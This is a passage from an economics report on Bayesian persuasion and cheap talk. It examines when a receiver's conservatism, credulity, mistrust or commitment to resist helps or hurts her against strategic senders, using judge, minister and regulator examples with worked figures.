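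The judge example shows how much harm this can do. Suppose the best available test is right 90% of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. A positive result makes guilt 79% likely. An honest investigator reports the result accurately, but the prosecutor may describe some negative results as incriminating, as long as he commits in advance to how often he will.

| χ | Right verdicts per 100 with an honest investigator | Right verdicts per 100 with the prosecutor |
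|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 86 |
| 0.65 | 70 | 70 |

At χ = 0.65 the judge convicts only if guilt is at least 87% likely, and no honest use of this test can establish that. She therefore acquits everyone and gets 20 fewer verdicts right than a rational judge would with the honest investigator. Against the prosecutor, the same bias neither hurts nor helps her. If he could have produced conclusive evidence, the bias would have led her to 96 right verdicts. So a receiver gains by demanding stronger evidence only if such evidence exists, and she risks losing good advice if some of her advisers are honest.

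In de Clippel and Zhang's manager example, the adviser Abe's interests only partly match the manager's, because he also wants to keep the job from going to Bob. Her conservatism (χ = 0.1) makes him more candid. If his venture gives her the same 1 or −2 that it gives him, her payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.3, as does his.

Good news now makes success 5/6 likely, so she should choose Bob when she hears it, but she mistakenly doesn't. If he would bring her 2 from success and −6 from failure, which fits her 80% threshold, choosing him after good news would give her an average of 0.4. She loses 0.1 through bad decisions caused by her bias, but she is still better off overall because Abe tells her more.

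More conservatism helps the manager up to a point. Once χ reaches 0.4, even conclusive good news no longer makes her prefer Bob, so Abe reveals everything and both get 0.5. Above χ = 2/3, no news is good enough for her to start the venture, and her payoff falls to 0. She then does worse than a rational manager, who would gain something from Abe's advice, whereas a judge who is too conservative does no worse than a rational judge.

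A similar trade-off arises when the receiver lets the sender interpret evidence for her. According to *The Design and Interpretation of Information*, the sender then provides better information than he would give a rational receiver, but his interpretations distort her belief. Which effect is larger depends on their preferences. When the gain in information outweighs the distortion, both are better off than under ordinary Bayesian persuasion.

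### Why no updating rule is safest in every case

De Clippel and Zhang's theorem that updating rules can't be ranked for every sender applies when the receiver's belief depends only on her prior and the true posterior, and different true posteriors always lead her to different beliefs. Bayes' rule meets both conditions, as does conservatism with any χ below 1. The theorem doesn't cover a receiver who never updates, because she keeps the same belief whatever the evidence.

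The proof builds a decision problem that exploits any difference between two rules. For example, a rational receiver and a conservative one with χ = 0.5 both start from a prior of 30%. The rational receiver believes guilt is exactly 50% likely when the true posterior is 50%, while the conservative one believes this when the true posterior is 70%.

Now suppose the receiver can bet on guilt or innocence at even odds, or not bet. She is willing not to bet only if she thinks guilt is exactly 50% likely. The sender gets nothing if she bets. If she doesn't, he gains 1 when the defendant is guilty and loses 1.5 when the defendant is innocent. When the conservative receiver thinks guilt is 50% likely, it is actually 70% likely, so the sender gets an average of 0.7 − 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.25 if she doesn't bet. With the rational receiver, guilt really is 50% likely and he gets an average of 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.5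 = −0.25, so he would rather face the conservative one.

Suppose instead that when the receiver doesn't bet, the sender gains 1 if the defendant is innocent and loses 0.7 if the defendant is guilty. The sender's expected payoff is then 0.15 when the rational receiver doesn't bet and −0.19 when the conservative one doesn't, so he prefers the rational receiver. De Clippel and Zhang show that for any two rules in the class, there is a problem in which the sender prefers the first and another in which he prefers the second.

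The theorem shows that a persuader whose payoff depends on the facts, and not only on the receiver's action, sometimes benefits from her conservatism. This refutes the most obvious argument that conservatism always protects her, namely that it always makes the persuader's job harder. But the theorem is about the persuader's payoff, so it doesn't show when the receiver gains.

Even a ranking for senders wouldn't show whether a bias helps the receiver, because a bias can help both or hurt both. Conservatism hurts the prosecutor and helps the judge, but it helps both Abe and his manager. In Pan and colleagues' example with three actions, the receiver with χ = 2/3 and the sender who knows her bias both do worse than if she were rational. Whether conservatism protects the receiver therefore depends on which actions she can take and what the sender wants.

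Whether a handicap helps the receiver can also depend on the number of possible facts. Su, Kempe and Subramanian (2021), in *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals*, study a rational receiver who can take the sender's preferred action only with limited probability. The sender likes that action more when it is also right for her, so the limit may lead him to reveal more about when to use it. They prove that, under mild conditions, a tighter limit never makes her worse off when there are two possible facts, but they give an example with more than two where this result fails. The conservative judge has a different handicap, but that example also has only two possible facts, so its result may not generalize.

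### A learner with no persuader

In all these cases, any gain comes from how the sender responds. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, find that conservatism can also help someone who learns alone. Their learner sees a long series of independent observations and tries to work out what process generates them. She has several candidate models, all of which may be wrong. After each observation, her new belief is a weighted average of her current belief and its Bayesian update. The weight on her current belief, which corresponds to χ, approaches 1 as observations accumulate, but slowly enough that she never stops learning. For example, it could be 1 − 1/n after n observations.

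In one of their examples, three outcomes each occur a third of the time. The learner has three models, each of which gives one outcome a probability of 1/5 and the other two 2/5. Suppose the outcomes come up 95, 100 and 105 times in 300 observations, an ordinary result. Each time an outcome occurs, the model that gives it 1/5 loses half its weight relative to the other two. A Bayesian who started with equal weights ends up about 97% sure of the first model and gives the first outcome a probability of only 21%. The conservative learner's weights converge to a third each, so the weighted average of the models gives every outcome its true probability.

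Bervoets and colleagues prove that the conservative learner's predictions always converge to the best mixture of her models, whereas a Bayesian's beliefs settle on the best single model, which may be a poor one. The mixture can correct the kind of mistake that Senkov and Kerman's company makes. If someone studying health wrongly assumes that diet and sleep are independent, all her models are wrong. A mixture of them can still reproduce the correlation between diet and sleep, so the conservative learner eventually predicts correctly while the Bayesian doesn't.

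The advantage exists only when all the models are wrong, because if one is right, both learners find it. The bias also differs from the judge's. The learner gives weight to her latest belief, which improves over time, whereas the judge always gives weight χ to her original prior. If the learner's χ stays constant, her belief never settles, although with χ close to 1 it is near the best mixture most of the time.

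So conservatism may have a benefit that doesn't depend on a sender knowing about it and adjusting to it. This could help explain why the habit survives, which was part of Sobel's original question. But the learner does best if she becomes more conservative as she gains experience, and the result doesn't tie her χ to the level that would protect her from a particular persuader. Someone whose χ had come close to 1 this way would be stubborn in the judge's position.

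## Theory: doubting the sender's commitment, ignoring it, or committing to resist

The receivers discussed so far know how the persuader has promised to produce his messages, even if they misjudge what a message implies. But his promise helps him only if the receiver believes it. She may ignore it, doubt it for good or bad reasons, or respond with a promise of her own.

### Ignoring the announcement

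Suppose the judge never looks at how the prosecutor designed his investigation and only hears whether it found the defendant guilty or innocent. The outcome depends on how she interprets that report.

Ignoring the commitment protects the judge only if she treats every report as worthless. In that case she acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time, as often as the rational judge. If she instead takes reports at face value, she becomes the gullible judge, who convicts everyone and is right only 30% of the time.

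Customers often face the same choice because sellers don't disclose their methods. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, study a platform whose customers see its forecasts but not the algorithm behind them. They call a forecast calibrated if the event happens as often as predicted, so a customer can safely take it at face value. The property site Redfin, for example, labels a home "hot" if it has at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya tracked 2,150 hot homes around Chicago in March 2018 and found that only 53% had an accepted offer in that time. In their model, a platform that faces no penalty for such errors can't persuade a rational customer to buy anything. If the penalty is large enough, the platform can do as well as if it had committed itself.

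A receiver is wrong to fall back on distrust when the sender has no reason to lie. *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021) gives an example in which the state of the world is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the receiver chooses a whole number from −2 to 2. She wants her number to equal the state, while the sender wants it to be twice the state. Each loses the square of the distance between her choice and the number they want.

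With no information the receiver chooses 0 and loses 1. The sender would like her to go further than she ever will, but he agrees with her about the direction, so the best he can do is reveal the state. A receiver who takes his report at face value matches the state and loses nothing, while one who treats it as worthless still chooses 0 and loses 1, so trusting him is now safer. A receiver who can't rely on the announcement therefore has to ask what the sender would gain by lying to her, which is the problem that models of cheap talk analyze.

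### A report that the sender may have altered

A receiver can partly believe a sender's promise, rather than ignore it or believe it completely, and she often has reason to. The law requires drug companies to report the results of many clinical trials, but *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) cites a finding that only about 41% of the trials due to report in 2018 and 2019 did so within the required year.

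Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, model a sender who publicly announces how an institution under his control will produce its report. With some probability, which they call the institution's credibility, the institution follows the announced procedure. Otherwise, the sender learns the facts and releases whatever message he likes. The receiver sees the message but can't tell whether the sender chose it.

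In their example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The firm can make a large investment, a small one or none, which are worth 2, 1 and 0 to the leader. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment earns the firm 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one, while a small investment earns 3/4 or loses 1/4. The firm therefore makes the large investment if it thinks a good economy is at least 75% likely, the small one if it thinks the chance is between 25% and 75%, and none if it thinks the chance is at most 25%. Without a report, it makes the small investment and earns 1/4 on average.

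The leader commissions a report from the central bank. If the bank is fully credible, the report that suits him best is right 75% of the time. Good news raises the firm's belief to 75%, so it makes the large investment. Bad news lowers its belief to 25%, and the firm still makes the small investment. The average investment is 1.5. The firm still earns only 1/4, because the small investment it would have made anyway would do just as well after either message.

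Now suppose the bank's credibility is 2/3. If the firm made the large investment after good news, the leader would release good news whenever he could interfere. Good news from the same official report would then make a good economy only 62.5% likely, too low for a large investment. The leader can make good news persuasive enough by commissioning a fully revealing report instead. The firm then hears good news in every good economy and, because of his interference, in a third of bad ones, so good news makes a good economy exactly 75% likely. Bad news proves that the economy is bad, and the firm stays out.

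The firm hears good news two-thirds of the time and earns 1/2 on average when it does, so it earns 1/3 overall. The table shows the outcomes at other levels of credibility, assuming, as Lipnowski and colleagues do, that the two sides play the equilibrium that is best for the leader.

| Credibility of the bank | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 to 1 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
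| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| below 2/3 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Lipnowski and colleagues call the firm's gain "productive mistrust". A fully credible bank never tells the firm for certain that the economy is bad, because the leader wants to keep the small investment. Once the firm suspects interference, the leader has to let the bank deliver worse bad news so that the firm will believe the good news.

Mild suspicion doesn't help the firm learn more, because as long as credibility is at least 3/4, the leader can make the official report just accurate enough to offset his own interference. Below 2/3, even a fully revealing report can't offset it, so he tells the firm nothing. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that a collapse like this can happen at some prior and some level of credibility, unless the sender would get his favorite outcome in every state by revealing the truth.

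The judge can't gain in this way, because the prosecutor's exonerating finding already proves innocence and he has no bad news left to hide. If the investigation is 80% credible, he makes the official version more accurate to allow for his tampering, and the two together still incriminate 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants. If credibility is below 4/7, the judge acquits everyone. She gets 70 verdicts right in both cases. Lipnowski and colleagues show that mistrust can't help the receiver when, as here, the sender's best policy either reveals the truth or wins him his favorite action. They also find that in almost all other problems, the receiver does better with a less credible sender at some priors and levels of credibility.

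Suspecting the sender of hiding evidence can also leave the receiver no better off. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, show that a sender who may have run extra tests and hidden the results needs stronger evidence from the test he discloses, but can often still produce the same beliefs as he could with commitment.

### Justified and mistaken doubt

The firm in the central bank example isn't biased, since it doubts the bank exactly as much as it should. To separate the effect of the doubt from the effect of the interference, suppose that the firm can be wrong about the bank's credibility and that the leader designs the report for the credibility the firm believes in. The payoffs in the example then give these results:

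| Credibility the firm believes in | Actual credibility | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.17 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.33 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the leader commissions a fully revealing report and the bank publishes it faithfully. The firm makes the large investment in every good economy and stays out of every bad one, so it earns as much as it could with perfect information. In the second row, the firm trusts a bank that the leader can influence, and earns less than it would with no report.

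In the table, interference always lowers the firm's profit for a given belief, and doubt raises it for a given level of interference. Productive mistrust therefore comes from the doubt, but a rational firm can doubt the bank only if the doubt is justified.

The 0.50 result is fragile because a leader who knew that the bank was honest would get an average investment of 1 whether he commissioned the fully revealing report or none. If the firm instead put credibility at 0.7, the leader would strictly prefer to inform it, and the firm would earn about 0.43.

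Doubt can help the judge too, but only when it is mistaken. Suppose she thinks the prosecutor's investigation is 80% credible when in fact he can't tamper with it at all. She will convict only if she expects at most 30 of the defendants he incriminates to be innocent. She believes that tampering, in 20% of cases, accounts for 14 of those 30. That leaves 16 for the official investigation in the other 80% of cases, or 20 per 100 cases. Since the official investigation actually handles every case, she convicts 20 innocent defendants and gets 80 of the 100 verdicts right.

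More generally, let b be the credibility she believes in and a the actual credibility. As long as b is at least 4/7, and the prosecutor knows b,

right verdicts per 100 = 30 + 40 × a/b

When the judge's doubt is accurate (a = b), she gets 70% of verdicts right. If the investigation is fully credible, her accuracy rises as her trust falls, reaching 100% at b = 4/7. Just below that, she acquits everyone and her accuracy drops back to 70%. Mistaken doubt therefore helps her much as conservatism does, and the benefit disappears just as suddenly. Mistaken trust lowers her accuracy, to only 62% if she fully believes a promise that holds 80% of the time.

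### Promising to resist

A receiver with no bias and no doubts might try to get the same protection deliberately. In *Resisting Persuasion*, Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris (2017) study a regulator who must decide whether to keep an industry's tax break. The industry's lobbyists want her to keep it and design a study to persuade her. Keeping it is right only if the companies would otherwise move abroad. As in the courtroom example, the prior probability of that is 30% and a right decision is worth 1, so without resistance she keeps the tax break 60% of the time and is right 70% of the time.

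Before the lobbyists commission their study, the regulator can publicly promise to abolish the tax break. Breaking the promise would cost her κ in lost credibility with voters. If p is the probability that the companies would leave, she now keeps the tax break only if p − κ is at least 1 − p, that is, if

p ≥ (1 + κ)/2

With κ = 0.4 she needs a probability of 70%, so she makes the right decision 87% of the time, as the judge with χ = 0.5 does. But she keeps the tax break 43% of the time and loses 0.4 whenever she does, an average loss of 0.17. Her net payoff is still 0.7.

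Tsakas and colleagues prove that no fixed cost can make the regulator better off. The lobbyists supply just enough evidence to offset the cost, leaving her indifferent between the two decisions. Her promise benefits only the public, which doesn't bear her political cost. The conservative judge, by contrast, keeps the whole benefit because she incurs no penalty when she convicts.

Voters might also reward a politician who keeps her word. If the reward is β, Tsakas and colleagues find that her payoff rises to 0.7 + β, however large κ is, provided β and κ together don't make persuasion impossible. That makes the promise worthwhile, but she could get the same 0.7 + β by abolishing the tax break without listening to the lobbyists, so their better evidence still adds nothing to her own payoff.

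She does better if the lobbyists don't know what the cost will be. Suppose she asks for legal advice that will arrive only after they have designed their study. With probability 1/2 the lawyers will object to the tax break, and keeping it will then cost her 1. Otherwise it will cost her nothing. The lobbyists have two sensible options:

- A weak study, which makes departure 50% likely when the news is bad, persuades her 60% of the time if the lawyers don't object and never if they do. The lobbyists succeed 30% of the time.
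- A fully revealing study persuades her whenever the companies would really leave, even if the lawyers object. The lobbyists again succeed 30% of the time.

The lobbyists are indifferent, and Tsakas and colleagues assume that they choose the study the regulator prefers. A slightly higher chance of a legal objection would give them a reason to choose it. With that study, the regulator always makes the right decision. She keeps the tax break 30% of the time and loses 1 in half of those cases, so her expected payoff is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85.

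She can lower her average cost further by spreading the cost over a range of values. In the best scheme, the cost is zero with probability 1/2 and is otherwise equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. To persuade her at every cost up to κ, the lobbyists have to raise her belief to (1 + κ)/2, which they can do with probability 0.6/(1 + κ). The probability that her cost is κ or less is (1 + κ)/2. The product of these two probabilities is 0.3 for every κ, so the lobbyists are again willing to reveal everything. Her average cost is now 1/4 each time she keeps the tax break, and her payoff is 1 − 0.3/4 = 0.925.

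The published version of *Resisting persuasion* (2021) has the same central result, that random costs can help the receiver and fixed ones can't. This result depends on the lobbyists designing their study before the lawyers give their advice. If the lobbyists could wait for the advice, they would design the study for a known cost, and the politician's payoff would fall back to 0.7. A real politician would also find it hard to set the odds and size of her embarrassment so precisely.

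### Holding out without a promise

A rational judge might announce that she won't convict unless guilt is at least 70% likely. The prosecutor can still present a finding that makes guilt 51% likely. If she then acquits, she will be right 49% of the time instead of 51%, so she convicts. Since the prosecutor can foresee this, her announcement doesn't change his investigation. The judge with χ = 0.5 doesn't need to announce anything, because after the same finding she thinks guilt is only about 40% likely and prefers to acquit.

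The rational judge therefore needs something that penalizes her for going back on her word or prevents her from doing so, such as a law that sets the standard of proof at 70%. Such a constraint helps only because the prosecutor chooses what evidence to create. Arieli and Stewart cite several papers on cases in which the sender already has his evidence and decides only what to show. These papers give conditions under which the receiver gains nothing by committing herself.

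A rational judge may not need to commit to resisting if the prosecutor can't tell her apart from conservative judges. Suppose some judges are rational and the rest have χ = 0.5. An investigation designed for the rational judges wins a conviction 60% of the time, but only from them. One designed for the conservative judges wins a conviction 43% of the time from both types. The prosecutor does better with the second investigation if more than 2/7 of the judges, about 29%, are conservative. The rational judges then get 87% of their verdicts right.

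This works only if the biased judges are still open to persuasion. The prosecutor doesn't try to persuade stubborn judges and designs his investigation for the others. A rational judge can therefore benefit from passing as moderately conservative, but not from passing as stubborn.

### A receiver with her own sources

A receiver who can investigate for herself can credibly threaten to do so, and the threat alone is enough to change what the sender tells her. In Matysková and Montes's model, the receiver hears the sender's message and can then buy more information before she acts. In their main example, the price is λ times the reduction in her uncertainty, measured by entropy. They prove that the sender loses nothing by using only policies after which she buys no more information, because he could give her any information she would have bought.

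Suppose λ = 1 for the judge. Removing all doubt from a case with even odds would cost her 0.69, more than the 0.5 she would gain, but a partial inquiry is worthwhile. She would start one whenever her belief in guilt was between 27% and 73%, and continue until it reached either end of that range. The prosecutor's best incriminating finding now makes guilt 73% likely, so she convicts without looking further. She gets 89% of her verdicts right and spends nothing on information.

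If her information costs half as much, the prosecutor needs a finding of 88%, and her accuracy rises to 96%. The required level approaches 100% as information gets cheaper but never reaches it, so she never demands more than he can prove. Matysková and Montes show that, under mild conditions, cheaper information never hurts the receiver when there are two states and two actions.

It can hurt the receiver when there are more actions. In their earlier example with choices from −2 to 2, suppose she now wants her choice to be twice the state, while the sender wants it to equal the state. If he told her everything, she would choose 2 or −2, which is too drastic for him. If she has no other source, he makes her 87.5% sure of the state, because if she were any surer she would no longer be willing to choose 1 or −1. She loses 2 on average, compared with 4 if she knew nothing.

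| Price of her own information (λ) | How sure the sender makes her | Her average loss |
|---|---|---|
| no sources available | 87.5% | 2.00 |
| 15 | 84.4% | 2.25 |
| just above 6 | 79% | 2.67 |
| below about 6 | 100% | 0 |

When the receiver can investigate and is 87.5% sure of the state, she is close enough to certainty to be tempted to find out the rest and then act drastically. The sender prevents this by telling her less, so she ends up with less information than if she couldn't investigate, even though she never does. Once information is easy enough for her to get, any investigation she began would end in a drastic choice. The sender can then no longer hold her to a mild one, so he reveals the state to make sure that she at least gets the direction right.

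The prosecutor responds to the same threat by telling the judge more, because he wants a conviction and she is less inclined to investigate the surer she is of guilt. The sender with the drastic receiver wants her to stay unsure, and he has to keep her far enough from certainty that finding out the rest isn't worthwhile. Matysková and Montes conclude that such a receiver might prefer to commit to having no sources. At λ = 15 this would reduce her loss by about 0.25, but only if the sender believed she couldn't return to her sources after hearing his message.

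## Theory: receivers facing senders who cannot commit

The prosecutor, the firm and the central bank could all promise, at least in part, how their messages would depend on the facts. Most advisers make no such promise and say whatever suits them once they learn the facts. A receiver's bias still affects what they say, because it changes what they gain by exaggerating or keeping quiet.

### Why a biased adviser stays vague

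Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, introduced the standard model of cheap talk, in which messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff and the sender cannot prove his claims. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024), in *Bayesian Bullshit*, set out the textbook version. The state θ, such as the right budget for a department, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The sender, a department head, knows θ, and the receiver, a minister, chooses the budget a. The minister loses (a − θ)² and the department head loses (a − θ − b)², so his ideal budget is always b higher than hers. The literature calls b the sender's bias, but this report calls it "the gap" to avoid confusion with the receiver's bias.

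Suppose the gap is 0.1. If the minister believed exact figures, the sender would add 0.1 to each. She would learn to subtract 0.1, he would then add 0.2, and soon she could learn nothing from an exact figure.

He can still tell her something by choosing between two vague messages, "low" when θ is below a cutoff t and "high" otherwise. She responds with the average state in each range, t/2 or (1 + t)/2. At the cutoff he must be indifferent between these two budgets, so the one he wants, t + b, has to lie halfway between them:

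t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = 0.5 − 2b

With a gap of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the two budgets are 0.15 and 0.65. When θ is 0.25, the sender would like a budget of 0.35, but he admits that the need is low because 0.15 is closer to 0.35 than 0.65 is. Vague messages work because exaggerating would then raise the budget by a large amount, past the level he wants.

A third message is possible only if the gap is at most 1/12, and once it reaches 1/4 he can't tell her anything. Talk is also uninformative when the sender wants the same action whatever the facts, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. The prosecutor is in that position, so without commitment he could tell the judge nothing, however conservative she was.

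The minister's average loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if she had no advice. The department head's is 0.041. His average loss always exceeds hers by b², here 0.01, because her budgets are right on average and so fall short of what he wants by an average of b. Anything that makes her better informed therefore reduces both their average losses by the same amount. If he could commit, he would reveal everything. Because he can't, both lose more than they would under full disclosure.

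### A receiver who responds too little

Lee, Lim and Zhao (2023), in *Cheap talk with prior-biased inferences*, study this model with a receiver who updates too little, keeping some weight on her prior. They find that the joint welfare of sender and receiver can then exceed the upper bound that applies with a rational receiver.

After a message with a true average state of m, the conservative minister chooses 0.5χ + (1 − χ)m, which is closer to 0.5 than it should be. Putting these budgets into the indifference condition gives a new cutoff:

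t = 0.5 − 2b/(1 + χ)

As χ rises, the cutoff moves toward 0.5, where it is most informative. The department head is more willing to admit that the need is low because he loses less by doing so. With a gap of 0.1 and χ = 0.25, the cutoff is 0.34 instead of 0.30.

Conservatism also makes room for more messages. If the minister knew θ exactly, she would still choose 0.5χ + (1 − χ)θ. The department head wants θ + b. These are equal when

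θ = 0.5 − b/χ

With a gap of 0.1 and χ = 0.25, they agree at θ = 0.1, where her pull toward the middle gives him exactly the extra 0.1 he wants. Near that point he has little reason to mislead her, so his messages can be very precise. In the most informative equilibrium, one message covers states from 0.4 to 1, the next covers 0.2 to 0.4, and the next 0.133 to 0.2. Each range is a third as wide as the one above it, and infinitely many of them approach 0.1. A similar series approaches 0.1 from below. At each boundary between two messages, the budget he wants is halfway between the budgets they produce. At θ = 0.4, for instance, he wants 0.5, and the two messages produce 0.35 and 0.65.

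Against this gain in information, the minister has to set the cost of using it badly. Let V be the variance of the true posterior averages, which measures how much the messages convey. A rational receiver loses 1/12 − V. A conservative one misses the best budget by χ times the distance between m and 0.5, which adds χ²V:

average loss = 1/12 − (1 − χ²)V

Even a little conservatism improves the messages, and it adds almost no loss of its own because χ² is tiny. The table shows the result for a gap of 0.1, and all losses in it are actual losses.

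| χ | Messages available | Minister's loss | Department head's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.027 | 0.037 |
| 0.25 | unlimited | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| 0.4 | unlimited | 0.028 | 0.038 |
| 0.5 | unlimited | 0.034 | 0.044 |
| 1 | none that she heeds | 0.083 | 0.093 |

Lee and colleagues state their result for joint welfare, but in the uniform case it also holds for each side separately. The minister's pull toward 0.5 cancels out on average, so the department head's loss still exceeds hers by exactly b². Any gain is therefore the same size for both, whereas in the courtroom the judge gained what the prosecutor lost.

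Like the judge, the minister can't tell that she has gained. At χ = 0.25, her average loss under her own beliefs is 0.047, higher than the rational minister's 0.031.

A rational minister might seek the same improvement by other means, such as having a mediator garble the department head's reports before they reach her. Alonso and Rantakari (2022), in *The Art of Brevity*, note that such arrangements work by introducing noise. But no arrangement can bring a rational receiver's loss below b(1 − b)/3, or 0.030 here, because noise that discourages exaggeration also degrades the information. Prior bias instead weakens the link between message and response while leaving the message's content intact, and Lee and colleagues attribute the gain from bias to this difference. They find that with enough prior bias, direct talk is better than any other way of communicating.

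In the uniform case, some degree of conservatism, such as χ = 2b, beats that limit for every gap below 1/2. For gaps between 1/4 and 1/2, a rational minister learns nothing useful from the department head directly, while a conservative one does if χ is greater than 4b − 1. For gaps above 1/2, no cheap talk is informative at any χ.

But the minister can't choose χ to suit each adviser. With χ = 0.25, she does better than a rational minister talking directly to the department head if the gap is between about 0.04 and 0.31. With a smaller gap she does worse, because a nearly honest adviser would have told her almost everything even without her bias, which only leads her to misuse the information. These figures also assume that the sender knows her χ and that the two sides reach the most informative equilibrium. Cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message,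 and conservatism doesn't rule it out.

### An adviser who may know nothing

A rational receiver also has reason to respond weakly if the sender may not know the facts. Srivastava and colleagues study this case to test the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's claim that bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies. Their bullshitter neither knows the state nor cares about it. He wants the highest action, or in another version the lowest, and the receiver knows which. She doesn't know whether she is facing him or an informed sender who wants an action b higher than she does.

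If the bullshitter wants a low action, he always says "low". The receiver therefore discounts that message and takes a more moderate action. The informed sender then loses less by saying "low", so he says it more often, as he did with the conservative minister. If the bullshitter wants a high action, the receiver discounts "high" instead, and the informed sender says "high" in even more states.

Applying their formulas to a gap of 0.2, and a 10% chance that the sender is uninformed, gives these results:

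| Possible uninformed sender | Informed sender's cutoff | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| Wants a low action | 0.23 | 0.054 |
| Wants a high action | 0.09 | 0.064 |

In the middle row, the receiver is better off even though one adviser in ten gives her no useful information. The benefit depends on how poorly the informed sender communicated without the bullshitter. With a gap of 0.1, the same 10% chance of a bullshitter who wants a low action raises the cutoff from 0.30 to 0.37, but the receiver's loss also rises, from 0.031 to 0.038. The informed sender's messages improve too little to make up for the useless ones.

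Srivastava and colleagues also consider a receiver who thinks that bullshitters of both kinds are equally likely. She discounts both messages and moves only part of the way from 0.5, much as a conservative receiver would, but her caution is correct. They find that she can gain if bullshitters are rare enough, and that informative talk becomes possible even for some gaps between 1/4 and 1/2. Someone who seems to underreact to advice may therefore just have a realistic view of her advisers.

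### Credulous receivers and inflated claims

A credulous receiver believes every claim. The department head would tell a credulous minister that the state is θ + 0.1 and get exactly the budget he wants. *Credulity, Lies, and Costly Talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) shows that if he can't tell whether the minister is credulous, he may reveal the state completely, through claims that overstate it.

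Suppose a fraction n of receivers are credulous and the rest are rational. The sender reports θ + k, and rational receivers know the amount of inflation, k, and subtract it. If he adds a little more, the rational receivers raise their actions by that amount, which he likes because they are b too low for him. The credulous ones also raise theirs, which he dislikes once k exceeds b, since their actions are already k − b too high for him. He stops when the two effects balance:

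(1 − n) × b = n × (k − b), which gives k = b/n

With a gap of 0.1 and a quarter of receivers credulous, the sender inflates every claim by 0.4. The rational receivers learn the state exactly and lose nothing, while the credulous ones overshoot by 0.4 and lose 0.16 each. Exaggeration hurts the sender because some receivers believe it, and this gives his claims a definite meaning for the rational receivers.

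The fewer credulous receivers there are, the worse they do. If only 10% are credulous, inflation rises to 1 and they lose 1 each. In the courtroom, a rational judge benefited from sharing the bench with conservative judges, who also benefited. Here the biased receivers protect the others but lose out themselves.

Full revelation requires that the sender never run out of higher claims to make. If the scale stops at 1, as it does for the minister, senders near the top can't inflate enough to distinguish themselves, so some of them make the same claim.

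Advertisers may also be able to make their audience more credulous. In the working paper *Cheap Talk and Advertising with Naive Receivers*, Zhou (2022) lets the sender pay to raise the probability that receivers believe him blindly. If receivers can see how much he has raised it, they can benefit and he may reveal everything, but full revelation fails if they can't.

### When it pays not to know the sender's motives

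If the minister is credulous and the department head knows it, he has no reason to push for more than the budget he wants. Her budget is at most 0.1 too high and she loses at most 0.01, less than the 0.031 that the rational minister loses or the 0.023 that the minister with χ = 0.25 loses. The rational minister is right to be suspicious, but her suspicion makes precise reports impossible, and she loses more from vague reports than she would from exaggerated ones.

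The same holds for any gap below about 0.29, because the credulous minister loses at most b², which is then less than a rational minister loses. This result requires a sender whose wishes follow the facts closely. Credulity did not protect the gullible judge, because the prosecutor wanted a conviction whatever the facts.

In *Strategic communication of narratives*, Bauch and Foerster (2024) find a similar result when the two sides disagree about how to interpret public evidence. In their example, voters can see the economic record but don't know which parts reflect a politician's skill and which reflect luck. A party insider knows, and wants voters to think well of the politician. He offers them a narrative, which in the model is an account of how the politician's skill produced the data.

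In their model, a naive voter adopts the insider's narrative if it fits the data better than the one she started with. An aware voter works out which narratives the insider would offer in which circumstances, and concludes only that the actual circumstances are among those in which he would offer this one.

Bauch and Foerster show that awareness limits the insider's power to mislead, since he can win over a naive voter in more circumstances than an aware one. But he responds to an aware voter by lumping many possible explanations together in one message, as the department head does with budgets. Some of the lost detail would have helped both sides, so the voter sometimes prefers to be naive. Naivety helps only when the extra detail is worth more than the protection from a slanted account.

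Telling the receiver about an expert's motives can therefore backfire. *To Disclose or Not to Disclose* studies cheap talk when the receiver is unsure of the expert's bias, and concludes that disclosing the bias never benefits either of them. This result applies to an expert who can only talk, and suspicion may be more useful to a receiver when the sender has evidence he could show her.

### Assuming the worst about silence

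Suppose a product's quality is a grade from 1 to 10. The seller can either prove the grade at no cost or say nothing, but he can't forge a proof. The buyer pays what she expects the grade to be.

If the buyer treats silence as proof of grade 1, every seller with a better grade shows it to her, and she learns everything. A rational buyer reaches the same conclusion by induction. If she knows that all sellers above grade k disclose, silence means grade k or lower. The average of those grades is below k unless k is 1, so a seller with grade k gains by disclosing too. Repeating this argument from k = 10 downward rules out silence for every grade except 1. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) credits this "unraveling" result to Grossman and Hart (1980) and Milgrom (1981).

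Ordinary conservatism doesn't stop the unraveling. A buyer with χ = 0.5 moves only halfway from her prior to the rational belief, whether she sees a proof or silence, so a seller who is better than the average silent seller still gains by disclosing. The bias doesn't help the buyer, because a rational buyer already learns everything, and it makes her misjudge the proofs.

She has a different problem if she believes proofs fully but doesn't draw the right conclusion from silence. Let quality be equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and suppose she applies conservatism only to silence. If sellers below a cutoff c stay silent, their true average is c/2, but she puts it at 0.5χ + (1 − χ) × c/2. The seller at the cutoff must be indifferent, so this estimate equals c, which gives

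c = χ/(1 + χ)

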